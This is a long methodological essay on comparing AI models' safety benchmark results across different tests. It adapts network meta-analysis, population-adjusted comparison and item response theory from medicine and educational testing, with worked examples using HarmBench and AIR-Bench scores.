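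The analyst should define the target population before calculating anything, because a random-effects average is a claim about a wider population than the scenarios tested. Ades and colleagues recommend specifying this population carefully, partly because doing so reduces heterogeneity. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

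For AI safety, the analyst can add a target mix of scenarios to the threat model, such as the shares of different harms, languages and attack methods that a particular user expects. The mix can determine which model is safer. In tests by Ford and colleagues, Qwen Omni was safer than Pixtral Large in English but slightly less safe in Spanish. At the attack success rates they measured, Qwen is safer overall only if more than about 11% of requests are in English. Such reversals are common enough in AI safety that their rarity in medicine, which Cochrane notes is sometimes a reason to report a single overall average there, is a weak argument for doing the same here.

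To apply a target, the analyst should estimate each model's rate within each category, average the rates using the target shares, and then convert the averages to log odds. Averaging the log-odds gaps directly would give a slightly different answer, because log odds are not proportional to rates.

Even with a target mix, studies within a category will still disagree, so the analyst needs a tau for each category or a common one for all. Users also want different mixes. When Gautam and colleagues compared the models Borealis and Gemma 3 for use in the Norwegian public sector, the safer choice depended on the type of scenario and on whether the buyer cared more about average scores or the worst failures. Publishing the results for each category would let each buyer apply its own mix.

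## Testing the result before relying on it

If a third study has tested B and C side by side, an analyst can compare its result with the indirect estimate. Medical reviewers have several versions of this consistency test. They also have ways of rating how much confidence a result deserves when the test is weak or impossible, as it often is for AI models.

### The difference around a loop

Three models form a closed loop if separate studies compared A with B, A with C, and B with C. The simplest check subtracts the indirect estimate from the direct one:

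loop difference = direct d(BC) − indirect d(BC)

As with an indirect comparison, the variances add up, and here there are three of them.

*Evaluating the Quality of Evidence from a Network Meta-Analysis* (Salanti, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2014) gives figures for a real loop. The trials tested treatments for ears that keep discharging through a perforated eardrum. An odds ratio above 1 means that more patients still had discharge after a week.

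| Comparison | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-quinolone against quinolone antibiotic | 1.46 | 0.378 | 0.10 |
| Antiseptic against quinolone antibiotic | 3.47 | 1.244 | 0.13 |
| Antiseptic against non-quinolone antibiotic | 1.69 | 0.525 | 0.28 |

The indirect estimate for antiseptic against non-quinolone antibiotic is 1.244 − 0.378 = 0.866, and the direct estimate is 0.525. The direct estimate minus the indirect one is −0.34, with a standard error of √0.51 = 0.71 and an interval of −1.74 to 1.06. The p-value is 0.63, so the loop passes the consistency test.

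Passing this test is only weak evidence that the direct and indirect estimates agree. The interval runs from a direct odds ratio about a sixth of the indirect one to one nearly three times as large. If the true odds ratios differed by a factor of two, a test with this standard error would detect the conflict only 16% of the time. The loop contains 16 trials, and almost no pair of AI models has that many.

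### Checking a whole network

In a larger network, node-splitting repeats this check for every pair with direct evidence. The analyst removes the direct evidence for one pair, estimates the difference from the rest of the network, and compares that estimate with the direct one. This can show where a conflict lies. *Comparative Effectiveness of Digital Exercise-Based Interventions for Improving Balance in Older Adults* found a conflict in one of its networks (p = 0.005), and node-splitting traced it to one pair of interventions, with a direct estimate of 1.61 and an indirect estimate of 0.19. The other 11 pairs showed no significant conflict.

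Studies of three or more models complicate the consistency check. If one study tests models A, B and C, the A–B and B–C differences always sum to the A–C difference, however biased the test was, so a loop inside that study can't fail the check.

Higgins, Jackson and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, test for inconsistency with the design-by-treatment interaction model. They define a study's design as the set of treatments it compared, and check whether the difference between the same two treatments changes from one design to another. Jackson, Boddington and White (2015), in *The design‐by‐treatment interaction model*, proved that every possible model of loop inconsistency is a special case of this model. Its additional parameters make a real conflict harder to detect.

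To count the independent conflicts that the model can test, take the number of AI models in each distinct design minus one, and add these up. Then subtract the number of AI models in the whole network minus one. With the designs AB, AC, BC and ABC, the count is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 3.

### The record in medicine

*Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2011) checked 112 loops containing 1,552 trials. The direct and indirect results conflicted significantly in 16 loops (14%), while chance alone would produce conflicts in about 5%. An earlier count had found conflicts in 3 of 44.

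Conflicts were more common in loops with few trials and for outcomes judged subjectively. Both conditions are normal in AI safety, where two models may share only one study and a grader decides what counts as unsafe. In the 65 loops that compared a newer or more intense treatment with an older or milder one, though, indirect comparisons did not systematically favour either.

The direct trials had found a significant winner for 39 of the 112 pairs. The indirect comparison found the same significant winner for 13 of these pairs and the opposite one for one pair. For the other 25, it was too imprecise to find a significant winner.

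Tests of whole networks have given similar results. Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of evidence of inconsistency and its association with network structural characteristics*, applied the design-by-treatment model to 201 published networks and found significant inconsistency in 14% of them, or 20% with a looser threshold of p < 0.10. Their 2013 study of 40 networks found inconsistency in about one in ten loops and one in eight networks.

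These percentages count only detected conflicts, so the true share depends on how often the tests miss one. Veroniki and colleagues estimate that 12% to 20% of networks are truly inconsistent, assuming the test detects 50% to 80% of real conflicts. If it detects only 20%, which is closer to the figure for the ear loop, the same calculation gives 60%. Nobody knows which assumption is right. Large variation between studies also makes conflicts harder to detect, because it widens the intervals around both estimates.

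Ades and colleagues doubt that we can infer much about careful modern analyses from the record. Many of the networks came from a period when reviewers freely combined very different trials. Two papers fitted models with and without inconsistency to the same data, and the treatments' ranking by expected effect was the same either way.

### Why safety networks offer little to test

The exercise with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a network can pass a consistency check without being tested. Six models took both HarmBench and AIR-Bench, so both studies have the same design, and the number of conflicts to test is 5 − 5 = 0. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude still fell from 1.45 on one benchmark to 0.39 on the other. In a design-by-treatment model, that change counts as ordinary variation between studies and can't show up as inconsistency.

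Hiding one score for each of those two models creates two designs with five models each, and the count rises to 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. All three possible conflicts concern the four models that took both tests. Those models' scores gave conflicting estimates of how the tests differed, which was a useful warning. But if the estimates had agreed perfectly, the network would have passed with the GPT-5 and Claude results still unchecked. A model that appears in only one study closes no loop between studies, so this check can't test its result. Newly released models, which people most want to compare, often appear in only one study.

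Even a real loop may be uninformative if it has only one study per side. Variation between studies (τ) alone gives the loop difference a variance of 3τ². If τ is 0.54, a typical value in medicine, the direct and indirect odds ratios could differ by up to a factor of six (1.83 in log odds) without giving the analyst reason to reject consistency, even with unlimited prompts. Ignoring τ makes the test far more sensitive, but a significant result may then reflect only the usual variation between studies.

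Medical networks can have the same weakness. In *Comparative Effectiveness and Safety of Acupuncture-Related Therapies for Psoriasis Vulgaris*, the network for the main severity score had one closed loop. The review reports p = 0.538 for all three comparisons in the loop. These results are a single check, because a loop of three comparisons has only one possible disagreement. The review correctly lists the remaining comparisons as impossible to check.

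*Comparative effects of different exercise modalities on executive function in children* is less careful. For one pair of treatments, the direct estimate was −2.12 and the indirect one −0.26. Because p was 0.146, the review concludes that the evidence is consistent and that transitivity holds. An eightfold difference with a wide interval supports neither conclusion. *NMAstudio 2.0* (Yu, Metelli and colleagues, 2026) states that transitivity can't be tested statistically. Chaimani and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether the interval includes differences large enough to matter.

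An analyst of safety results should publish how many conflicts the network could reveal and how many of those involve the models being compared. If none do, reporting "no inconsistency found" is misleading.

### Hiding known results

AI researchers can run a much stronger check than most medical reviewers. Some evaluators have run many models on many scenario sets, which gives a complete table of results. An analyst can hide part of the table, estimate the hidden differences indirectly, and compare the estimates with the real results. Repeating this hundreds of times would measure how often the method fails, since one test on one pair of models reveals little.

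The analyst should start with counts for each model, scenario set and type of harm, all from the same grader. Before looking at the scores, the analyst should decide which scenario sets are similar enough to link, so that the trial tests the method as a careful person would use it. Repeating the trial with the rejected links included shows whether those decisions helped.

Which results the analyst hides matters more than how many. Random hiding leaves most models with several visible results, which makes the hidden ones too easy to predict. In practice, a developer's whole family of models may be missing from a rival's test, and a new model may have only one result. The analyst should hide results in ways that reproduce these gaps, and in some rounds should keep only old models as common comparators. The analyst should also re-estimate τ in every round, using only the visible results.

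The trial should produce at least three figures:

- the share of pairs that the estimate puts in the wrong order, with near-ties counted separately
- the average absolute error in log odds
- the share of hidden results that fall inside their 95% intervals, after allowing for sampling error in the hidden results themselves.

The analyst should also calculate the first two figures for a plain comparison of raw scores. If the indirect method does no better than that comparison, there is no reason to use it.

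The November 2025 scores are enough for a small version of this test. The six models form 15 pairs. For each pair, we hide one model's HarmBench score and the other's AIR-Bench score, estimate the gap through the remaining four models, then swap which score is hidden for each model and repeat. This gives 30 estimates, and we compare each with the direct gap on both benchmarks, making 60 comparisons. As before, the intervals assume 400 independent prompts for HarmBench, 5,694 for AIR-Bench, and no variation between studies.

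| Measure | Indirect comparison | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 4 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Average absolute error (log odds) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Direct gap inside the 95% range | 32 of 60 | not calculated |

The indirect comparison did slightly worse than comparing the raw scores. Its intervals were also far too narrow, covering 53% of the direct results instead of 95%. Both methods made two errors that no single estimate could avoid, because the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro switches between the tests. The indirect method's other two errors involved GPT-5 and Claude.

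Raw scores did well because the two tests happen to be about equally hard. If one test had been much harder, as HarmBench becomes when an automated attack is applied to its prompts, the raw comparison would have done far worse. The trial is also tiny. Its 60 comparisons reuse the same 12 scores, and GPT-5 alone accounts for more than half of the indirect method's total error. The low coverage is more worrying because it comes from ignoring differences between tests, and most pairs of safety tests probably differ at least as much as these two.

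Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the HarmBench results, but the gaps were scattered and most of each model's results stayed visible. Linking two tests that share only a few models is much harder.

### Rating confidence

When no check is possible, reviewers have to judge how much to trust the estimate. Most medical reviews use GRADE, which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, disagreement between them, a poor match to the question, imprecision, or signs of unpublished results.

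Chaimani and colleagues describe two rules that Puhan and colleagues used to extend GRADE to networks. An indirect estimate gets the lower of the ratings given to the two direct comparisons behind it. If there is also direct evidence, the combined estimate gets the higher of the direct and indirect ratings. Ades and colleagues object that if reviewers also choose the better-rated estimate whenever the direct and indirect estimates disagree, they can conclude that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

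Salanti and colleagues instead weight each piece of direct evidence by its contribution to the final estimate. In a triangle with equal variances, the combined estimate for A and B gets 50% of its information from direct trials and 25% from each of the other two sides. In the ear network, the direct trials of antiseptic against non-quinolone antibiotic had a high risk of bias, which would normally lower the rating by two levels. But they contributed only 26% of the information, and the weighted average reduction across all the evidence was 0.95 levels, which rounds to one.

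That approach became CINeMA (Nikolakopoulou, Higgins and colleagues, 2020), in which the reviewer records no concerns, some concerns or major concerns for each of six domains. The table applies these domains to one indirect comparison from the exercise, in which GPT-5 has only its HarmBench score and Claude has only its AIR-Bench score. The estimate is 1.86 in favour of GPT-5, with an interval of 1.15 to 2.58.

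| Domain | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Within-study bias | Identical prompts for every model, but AI graders with unknown error rates for each one | Some concerns |
| Reporting bias | Stanford ran the tests, not the developers | No concerns |
| Indirectness | A quarter of HarmBench asks for copyrighted text, and the mix of harms differs | Major concerns |
| Imprecision | The whole interval favours GPT-5 by a clear margin | No concerns |
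| Heterogeneity | With τ at 0.54, the range for a new test is about 0.1 to 3.6 | Some concerns |
| Incoherence | The shared models disagree (p = 0.02), and no loop includes GPT-5 or Claude | Major concerns |

The judgements on imprecision and heterogeneity depend on the smallest difference that matters. The table treats odds within 25% of each other (about 0.22 in log odds) as equal. Medical reviewers can often base this threshold on what patients consider important. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of non-pharmacological interventions in fibromyalgia*, for example, uses two points on an 11-point pain scale. For AI safety, the analyst would have to choose a threshold and defend it.

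The overall rating should be low. The indirectness, heterogeneity and incoherence domains partly describe the same problem, which is that the two tests favour different models, so lowering the rating separately for each would count it three times. The GRADE rules also give a low rating. Each half of the comparison is rated moderate because of the graders, and the poor match between the tests lowers the rating one more level.

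There is little evidence that such ratings predict errors. Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues found that scores for the similarity and consistency of trials poorly predicted whether direct and indirect results would disagree (*Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, 2013). A masking trial could test the ratings directly for AI if analysts rated each estimate before seeing the hidden result.

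### How large a bias would change the decision

Ades and colleagues also object that the confidence ratings in both GRADE and CINeMA have no connection with the decision. A choice may be secure against any plausible error even though the evidence for it is weak, and two options may be nearly tied despite strong evidence. They prefer threshold analysis, which calculates how far a piece of evidence would have to change before the recommendation changed. Reviewers can then concentrate on the few results that could change the recommendation instead of rating everything.

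Suppose a buyer uses the comparison in the table to choose the safer model. A bias of 1.86 in GPT-5's favour would be enough to make that choice wrong. For the bias to be that large, GPT-5's true HarmBench score would have to be 0.88 instead of 0.98. The graders, two large models, would then have caught only 8 of about 46 unsafe responses, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, Claude's true AIR-Bench score would have to be 0.98 instead of 0.90.

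A smaller bias can overturn a stronger claim. Suppose the buyer will pay extra for GPT-5 only if its odds of a safe response are at least twice Claude's. The estimate then has to stay above 0.69, and a bias of 1.17 would change the decision. For the bias to be that large, GPT-5's true HarmBench score would have to be 0.94.

When the opposite two scores were hidden, the estimate was −0.02, which slightly favours Claude. Any bias larger than 0.02 would reverse that result, so the analyst should not recommend one model over the other.

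The difficult part is deciding how much bias is plausible. A masking trial can supply a figure if it includes suitable models. In a trial using only the four models with both scores visible, the largest error would have been 0.41, and the analyst would have trusted both claims about GPT-5. The actual error, measured against the direct result on AIR-Bench, was 1.47. GPT-5 was still the safer model on that test, but its odds of a safe response were only about one and a half times Claude's. The four visible models, all much weaker, shifted far less between tests than GPT-5 did. A masking trial for leading models must therefore hide the results of other leading models.

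## What to do when the studies share no model

Every method described so far needs a chain of studies that connects the two models, which developers' in-house tests often don't provide. An analyst then has to replace the missing link with an assumption or run a new test that supplies it. Medical statisticians have mostly had to rely on assumptions, but AI evaluators can often run the test.

### What the data leave undetermined

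*Connecting a disconnected trial network with a new trial* (McKeen, Morris and colleagues, 2023) shows how many differences between treatments can be estimated when a network is disconnected. A network of T treatments has T − 1 independent differences, but if the network is in K separate pieces, the data determine only T − K of them. With five models from one developer and four from another, the data determine seven of the eight differences, but not the one between the two developers.

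Some medical reviewers make no comparison between groups of trials that share no treatment. In *Comparative effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for post-stroke upper limb motor dysfunction*, the trials for one outcome fell into three such groups, and the review gave no relative effects or rankings for that outcome. *Community based complex interventions to sustain independence in older people* analysed its two groups as separate networks.

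### Assuming that test difficulty follows a distribution

One way to continue is to make an assumption about the study levels, which for AI models are mainly the difficulties of the tests. Suppose model A took many tests, but not the one that C took. The analyst treats A's log odds on every test, including C's, as draws from one distribution:

A's log odds on test i ~ Normal(m, σ²)

The analyst estimates m and σ from the tests that A did take, then compares C's result with m, the prediction for A. This requires only published rates, but it adds σ² to the variance. If σ is 1, the margin of error for the log odds ratio is at least 1.96 even with unlimited prompts, so the true odds ratio could be seven times larger or smaller than the estimate. A spread that wide is realistic, since adding an automated attack to HarmBench raised Claude 3 Haiku's log odds of an unsafe response by 1.84.

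The assumption also fails if C's test is unusual, as OpenAI's deliberately difficult set of harmful requests probably is.

*Network Meta-analysis on Disconnected Evidence Networks When Only Aggregate Data Are Available* tested this approach on trials of stroke prevention by cutting the links to one drug, dabigatran, and trying to recover the full network's estimates. For a 150 mg dose, the full network gave a log odds ratio of −0.28, and the prediction method gave −0.19, with an interval from −1.98 to 1.71. The method did worse on bleeding, where its intervals often missed the full network's estimate for one small trial.

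The paper also simulated networks in which the true effects averaged 0.5. For disconnected treatments, the bias ranged from −0.10 to 0.40, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 64% to 94% of the time. Having 50 connected trials instead of five did not reduce the bias. An alternative method, which takes the level from the single most similar trial, had about the same bias, but its intervals contained the true value only 30% to 82% of the time.

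### Adjusting one study to match the other

A drug company usually has data on each patient in its own trial but only published averages from a competitor's. *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal* (Phillippo, Ades and colleagues, 2017) describes two methods for this situation.

Matching-adjusted indirect comparison reweights the company's patients. A patient with characteristics x gets the weight exp(a·x), and the analyst chooses a so that the weighted averages of those characteristics equal the competitor's published averages. The weighted outcomes then estimate how the company's drug would have done in the competitor's trial. The effective sample size is roughly (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If a few patients have most of the total weight, the effective sample size is small and the estimate is unstable.

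Simulated treatment comparison instead uses regression to model how outcomes depend on patients' characteristics in the company's trial, then predicts how the competitor's patients would have done in that trial. Entering the average characteristics of the competitor's patients into a log-odds regression gives a biased answer, because the outcome for an average patient differs from the average outcome across patients.

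Both methods have an anchored and an unanchored version. If both trials included A, the analyst adjusts A and B together:

B − C = (adjusted B − adjusted A) − (C − A)

If they share no treatment, the analyst can only calculate

B − C = adjusted B − C

The anchored version assumes that no unmeasured effect modifier differs between the trials. The unanchored version assumes that the analyst has adjusted for everything that differs between the trials and affects outcomes under any treatment. Phillippo and colleagues call this assumption "widely accepted to be very hard to meet" and warn that the remaining bias could be larger than the effect itself. Drug companies often rely on it anyway. The consultancy OPEN Health reviewed British drug appraisals from April 2021 to March 2024 that used these adjustments on time-to-event outcomes, such as survival, and found that 81% reported only unanchored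 results.

Both methods also compare the drugs only for the population in the competitor's trial. Two manufacturers of drugs for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis, each reweighted their own trial to match the other's, and each found its own drug better. Phillippo and colleagues point out that both results could be right, each for the population it was reweighted to match. Choosing between them depends on which population is closer to the patients who will take the drug.

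Multilevel network meta-regression removes this restriction. It fits one model of individual outcomes to all the studies. For a study with only published totals, it averages the predictions over that study's mix of patients and fits the average to the published result. Ades and colleagues favour this method because it handles networks of any size and can estimate effects for any chosen population. In practice, analysts often have to assume that each effect modifier has the same influence on every drug in a class. For AI, that could mean assuming that role-play raises every model's log odds by the same amount, which is doubtful when models have different weaknesses.

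The standard version still needs a connected network. *Anchors Away* (Chandler and Ishak, 2026) adapts it for studies with no common comparator. In simulations without unmeasured confounding, the adapted method had little bias for the comparator's population. It was biased for other populations when patients' characteristics strongly affected the two treatments in different ways, but adding subgroup results mostly fixed this. Chandler and Ishak stress that their method still requires all the assumptions of an unanchored comparison, and they prefer anchored methods wherever possible.

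### Reweighting AI test results

The same adjustment works on prompts. In this invented example, no model took both tests. B's evaluator kept the result for every prompt, but C's evaluator published only a total and the mix of prompts.

| Test | Direct requests | Role-play requests | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | 300 prompts, 5% unsafe | 100 prompts, 25% unsafe | 10% |
| C's | 100 prompts | 300 prompts | 15% |

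B looks safer, but its test had far fewer role-play requests than C's. Weighting each direct request in B's test by 1/3 and each role-play request by 3 matches C's mix and raises B's rate to 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20%, so C now looks safer. The difference is 0.35 in log odds, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.83. Reweighting also cuts the effective size of B's test from 400 prompts to about 171. A regression with one term for role-play would also give 20% if its predictions were averaged over C's prompts, but a single prediction for C's average prompt would wrongly give 17%.

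The result depends on which mix of requests the analyst uses. If C had complied with 9% of direct requests and 17% of role-play requests, C's evaluator could reweight those results to match the mix in B's test. That would give C a compliance rate of 11%, slightly worse than B's 10%. This is another reason to choose the target mix in advance.

An unmeasured difference in difficulty is a more serious problem. C's role-play prompts might be less persuasive than B's. If C's test is easier by 0.35 in log odds after matching the mix, two equally safe models would produce the result above. A difference of that size would not be unusual, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's log odds changed by 0.43 between HarmBench and AIR-Bench. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not reveal this difference.

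Results from a third model, A, on both tests would reveal any difference in difficulty that the mix of requests doesn't explain. Suppose A complied with 10% of direct requests and 40% of role-play requests on B's test, which gives 32.5% when reweighted to the mix in C's test. If A's actual rate on C's test was 25%, then C's test is easier than its mix suggests, by 0.37 in log odds. After adjusting for this, the estimated difference between B and C (B minus C) is −0.02 in log odds, practically a tie.

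Reweighting also cannot correct for anything that was the same throughout a study, such as the grader or the number of attempts. It cannot account for role-play requests if B's test had none.

Sometimes a network is broken only because the analyst split one model into several nodes. If one study ran a model at low reasoning effort and another ran it at high effort, a curve relating effort to safety could reconnect the two studies. *Joining the Dots* does this with drug doses, using only differences within trials, and analysts can check how well the curve fits. For AI models, one curve may not fit every model, since turning thinking off had opposite effects on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Gray Swan's coding test.

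Another option is component network meta-analysis, which assumes that the effect of a combination of treatments is the sum of the effects of its parts. Tu and colleagues used it to connect four separate groups of dental trials. An analyst comparing AI models could use it to estimate separate effects for the model and an external filter, if the filter changes every model's log odds by the same amount.

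### Running the missing test

If B is still available and C's scenarios are public, the evaluator should run B on those scenarios and rerun C at the same time with the same grader and settings, in case C or its safeguards have changed. There is then little reason to reweight anything.

Adding a few more models makes the new test much more useful. A network split into K unconnected groups lacks K − 1 differences, and one study with a model from each group supplies them all. A good bridging study would include B, C, one model from each other group of interest, and an open-weight model that anyone can rerun later. If a previously tested model is available only through a hosted service, the evaluator should check that it hasn't changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this by comparing new responses to 500 chosen prompts with stored ones, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models.

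The number of prompts depends on the difference the evaluator wants to detect. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number per model for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates. Separating 10% from 15% takes about 680 prompts per model.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number considerably, depending on the share of prompts on which exactly one model fails. If the models fail independently, that share is 22% and using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the share is about 11% and 350 prompts are enough. If every prompt that breaks the safer model also breaks the other one, the share is 5% and about 155 prompts are enough. A pilot run of 100 prompts would give a rough estimate of the share. All these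 figures assume independent prompts.

A bridging study doesn't have to include both of the models being compared. McKeen and colleagues show this with a network of cattle vaccines. They wanted to compare two vaccines, one of which had an estimated disease rate of only 3.6%. With a new trial of 20 animals, replacing that vaccine with a more typical one gave a variance of 2.23, compared with 3.51 for a direct trial. When they considered trials of 50 or more animals, the direct comparison was best.

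Safe AI models also have extreme failure rates, close to zero, so the same thing can happen with much larger tests. Suppose B fails 1% of the time and C fails 0.5% of the time. A direct test with 400 separate prompts per model gives a variance of 0.755. Now suppose B and C had each also been compared, on 5,000 prompts, with a different old model that fails half the time. Testing the two old models against each other on 400 prompts would complete the chain and give a total variance of 0.082.

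However, McKeen and colleagues' formulas leave out variation between studies. This variation adds τ² to the variance for each gap, so it adds 3τ² for the chain, which has three gaps, and τ² for the direct test, which has one. With τ at 0.54, the total variance is 0.96 for the chain and 1.05 for the direct test. The chain's large advantage almost disappears, and a bigger direct test would easily beat the chain.

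### Cutting the cost with short tests

If a benchmark already has results from many models, a new model may not need to take all of it. An analyst can use those results to estimate how difficult each prompt is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the new model's safety, gives the model the most informative prompt for that estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapted this procedure from educational testing. On the knowledge test MMLU, it gave more stable results than random selection with one-fiftieth of the questions, and better predicted performance on a related test.

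Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen prompts can recover a model's score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, reducing the cost by 97% to 99%. Adaptive selection had 18% to 34% lower error than ten random prompts. With 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested how well short tests reproduce the ranking of models on a full benchmark. For each benchmark, they repeatedly set aside ten models and used the others to calibrate the prompts. The table gives the number of adaptively selected prompts needed for a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full test, except for SafetyBench, where adaptive selection had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 prompts.

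| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive prompts | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

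Random selection did as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench. Most of the saving therefore comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, and adaptive selection adds to the saving on only some of them.

A short test may fail to separate two similar models even if it has a high rank correlation across a mixed group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a fixed 25-prompt test of refusal strictness, with a typical error of 0.047 on a score from 0 to 1. If the errors for two models are independent, the typical error in their difference is 0.066, which is larger than the 0.05 gap between unsafe rates of 10% and 15%. Short tests are good for roughly placing many models and finding the close pairs, which then need a full bridging study.

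Adaptive tests also give different prompts to different models, so they lose the benefit of pairing and depend heavily on the calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that the estimates for each prompt are specific to the models used for calibration. A new model that is much safer than those may pass every prompt. A fixed short test is usually better for a bridging study because every model gets the same prompts.

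### When a direct bridge is impossible

If a developer has retired B, nobody can run it on new scenarios. The analyst may still be able to test C against another model from B's original study, which links B to C through two comparisons: B with that model, and that model with C. If C has also been retired, testing two surviving models against each other, one from each original study, links B to C through three comparisons. With τ at 0.54, that chain has a margin of error of 1.83 in log odds even with unlimited prompts, so it could reveal only a very large difference. Developers could avoid this problem by testing a model alongside its successors before retiring it.

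Secret scenarios are easier to deal with if the evaluator cooperates. A developer that can't release its prompts can run an open-weight model on them and publish the number of failures next to its own models' results, without revealing any of the prompts. Ideally, every developer would use the same open-weight model.

If the developer refuses, or no model from the original study is still available, the analyst can make only an unanchored comparison. Phillippo and colleagues recommend that anyone who presents one also estimate how large the remaining bias could be. For AI results, the analyst could take pairs of similar public tests, reweight one to match the other, and measure how much the same models' log odds still differ between the two. If those differences are as large as the estimated gap between B and C, the analyst should report the two groups of models separately.

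## Linking tests through item and benchmark difficulty

AI researchers already have a method, taken from educational testing, for comparing models tested on different benchmarks. Like the method from medicine, it estimates one number for each model and at least one for each test. So far researchers have used it mainly to measure capability.

### The item response formula

Item response theory works from the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question, or item, is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to safety by treating models as test-takers, prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers. They gave the probability that model m passes item j as

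P(pass) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log odds back into a probability. Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and discrimination sets how quickly that chance changes on either side. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and a model one unit below it passes 27%. If a is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

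The Rasch model is a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. Statistical tests rejected it on all eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

### How testers put two exams on one scale

An exam board that writes a new paper every year can't compare raw marks across years, because a lower average could mean harder questions or weaker students. The three main ways to tell these apart are to have the same students sit both papers, to assign the papers to students at random, and to put a common set of questions, called anchor items, in both.

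A common comparator links two tests in the same way as a student who sat both papers. Randomly assigning models to tests is little use, because a few dozen models from a handful of developers are too few for chance to balance the groups. Anchor items are more promising. Two developers could each add the same 100 prompts to their private tests and agree on a grader and settings. All their models would then have taken the same small test, and the private prompts would make the estimates more precise.

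If an analyst fits each developer's results separately, each fit has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The analyst converts the second scale to the first with θ₁ = Aθ₂ + B, choosing A and B so that the anchor items' difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation after conversion as in the first fit. Suppose the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.8 in the first fit, and they are −0.3 and 1.0 in the second. Then A is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8 and B is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. A model with an ability of 1.5 on the second scale has an ability of 1.64 on the first.

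The conversion is inaccurate if the anchor items are harder for one developer's models than for equally able models from the other. Stewart and colleagues checked for this problem by searching for HarmBench prompts on which matched OpenAI and Anthropic models differed.

### Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone

Evaluators often publish only a benchmark's total score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore applied the formula to whole benchmarks instead of items. The team came from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

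score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope.

The fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because a benchmark's difficulty is easier to estimate when the models tested on it were also tested on many others. It minimised the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values.

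The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

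The formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared the models' estimated capabilities with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete half the time. The estimated capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while scores on individual benchmarks explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the scale measures something real. Safety researchers have no comparable independent measure to check a scale against.

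In another check, they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the fit was just as good. So the capability data don't show that log odds are the right scale. The choice matters more for safety than for capability, because the two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where many safety scores lie.

### How the index is built now

Epoch AI publishes an ongoing version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Before fitting, it rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing earns zero. It also corrects for known errors, such as the 43% error rate in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. If a model has several scores on one benchmark,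 for example at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest.

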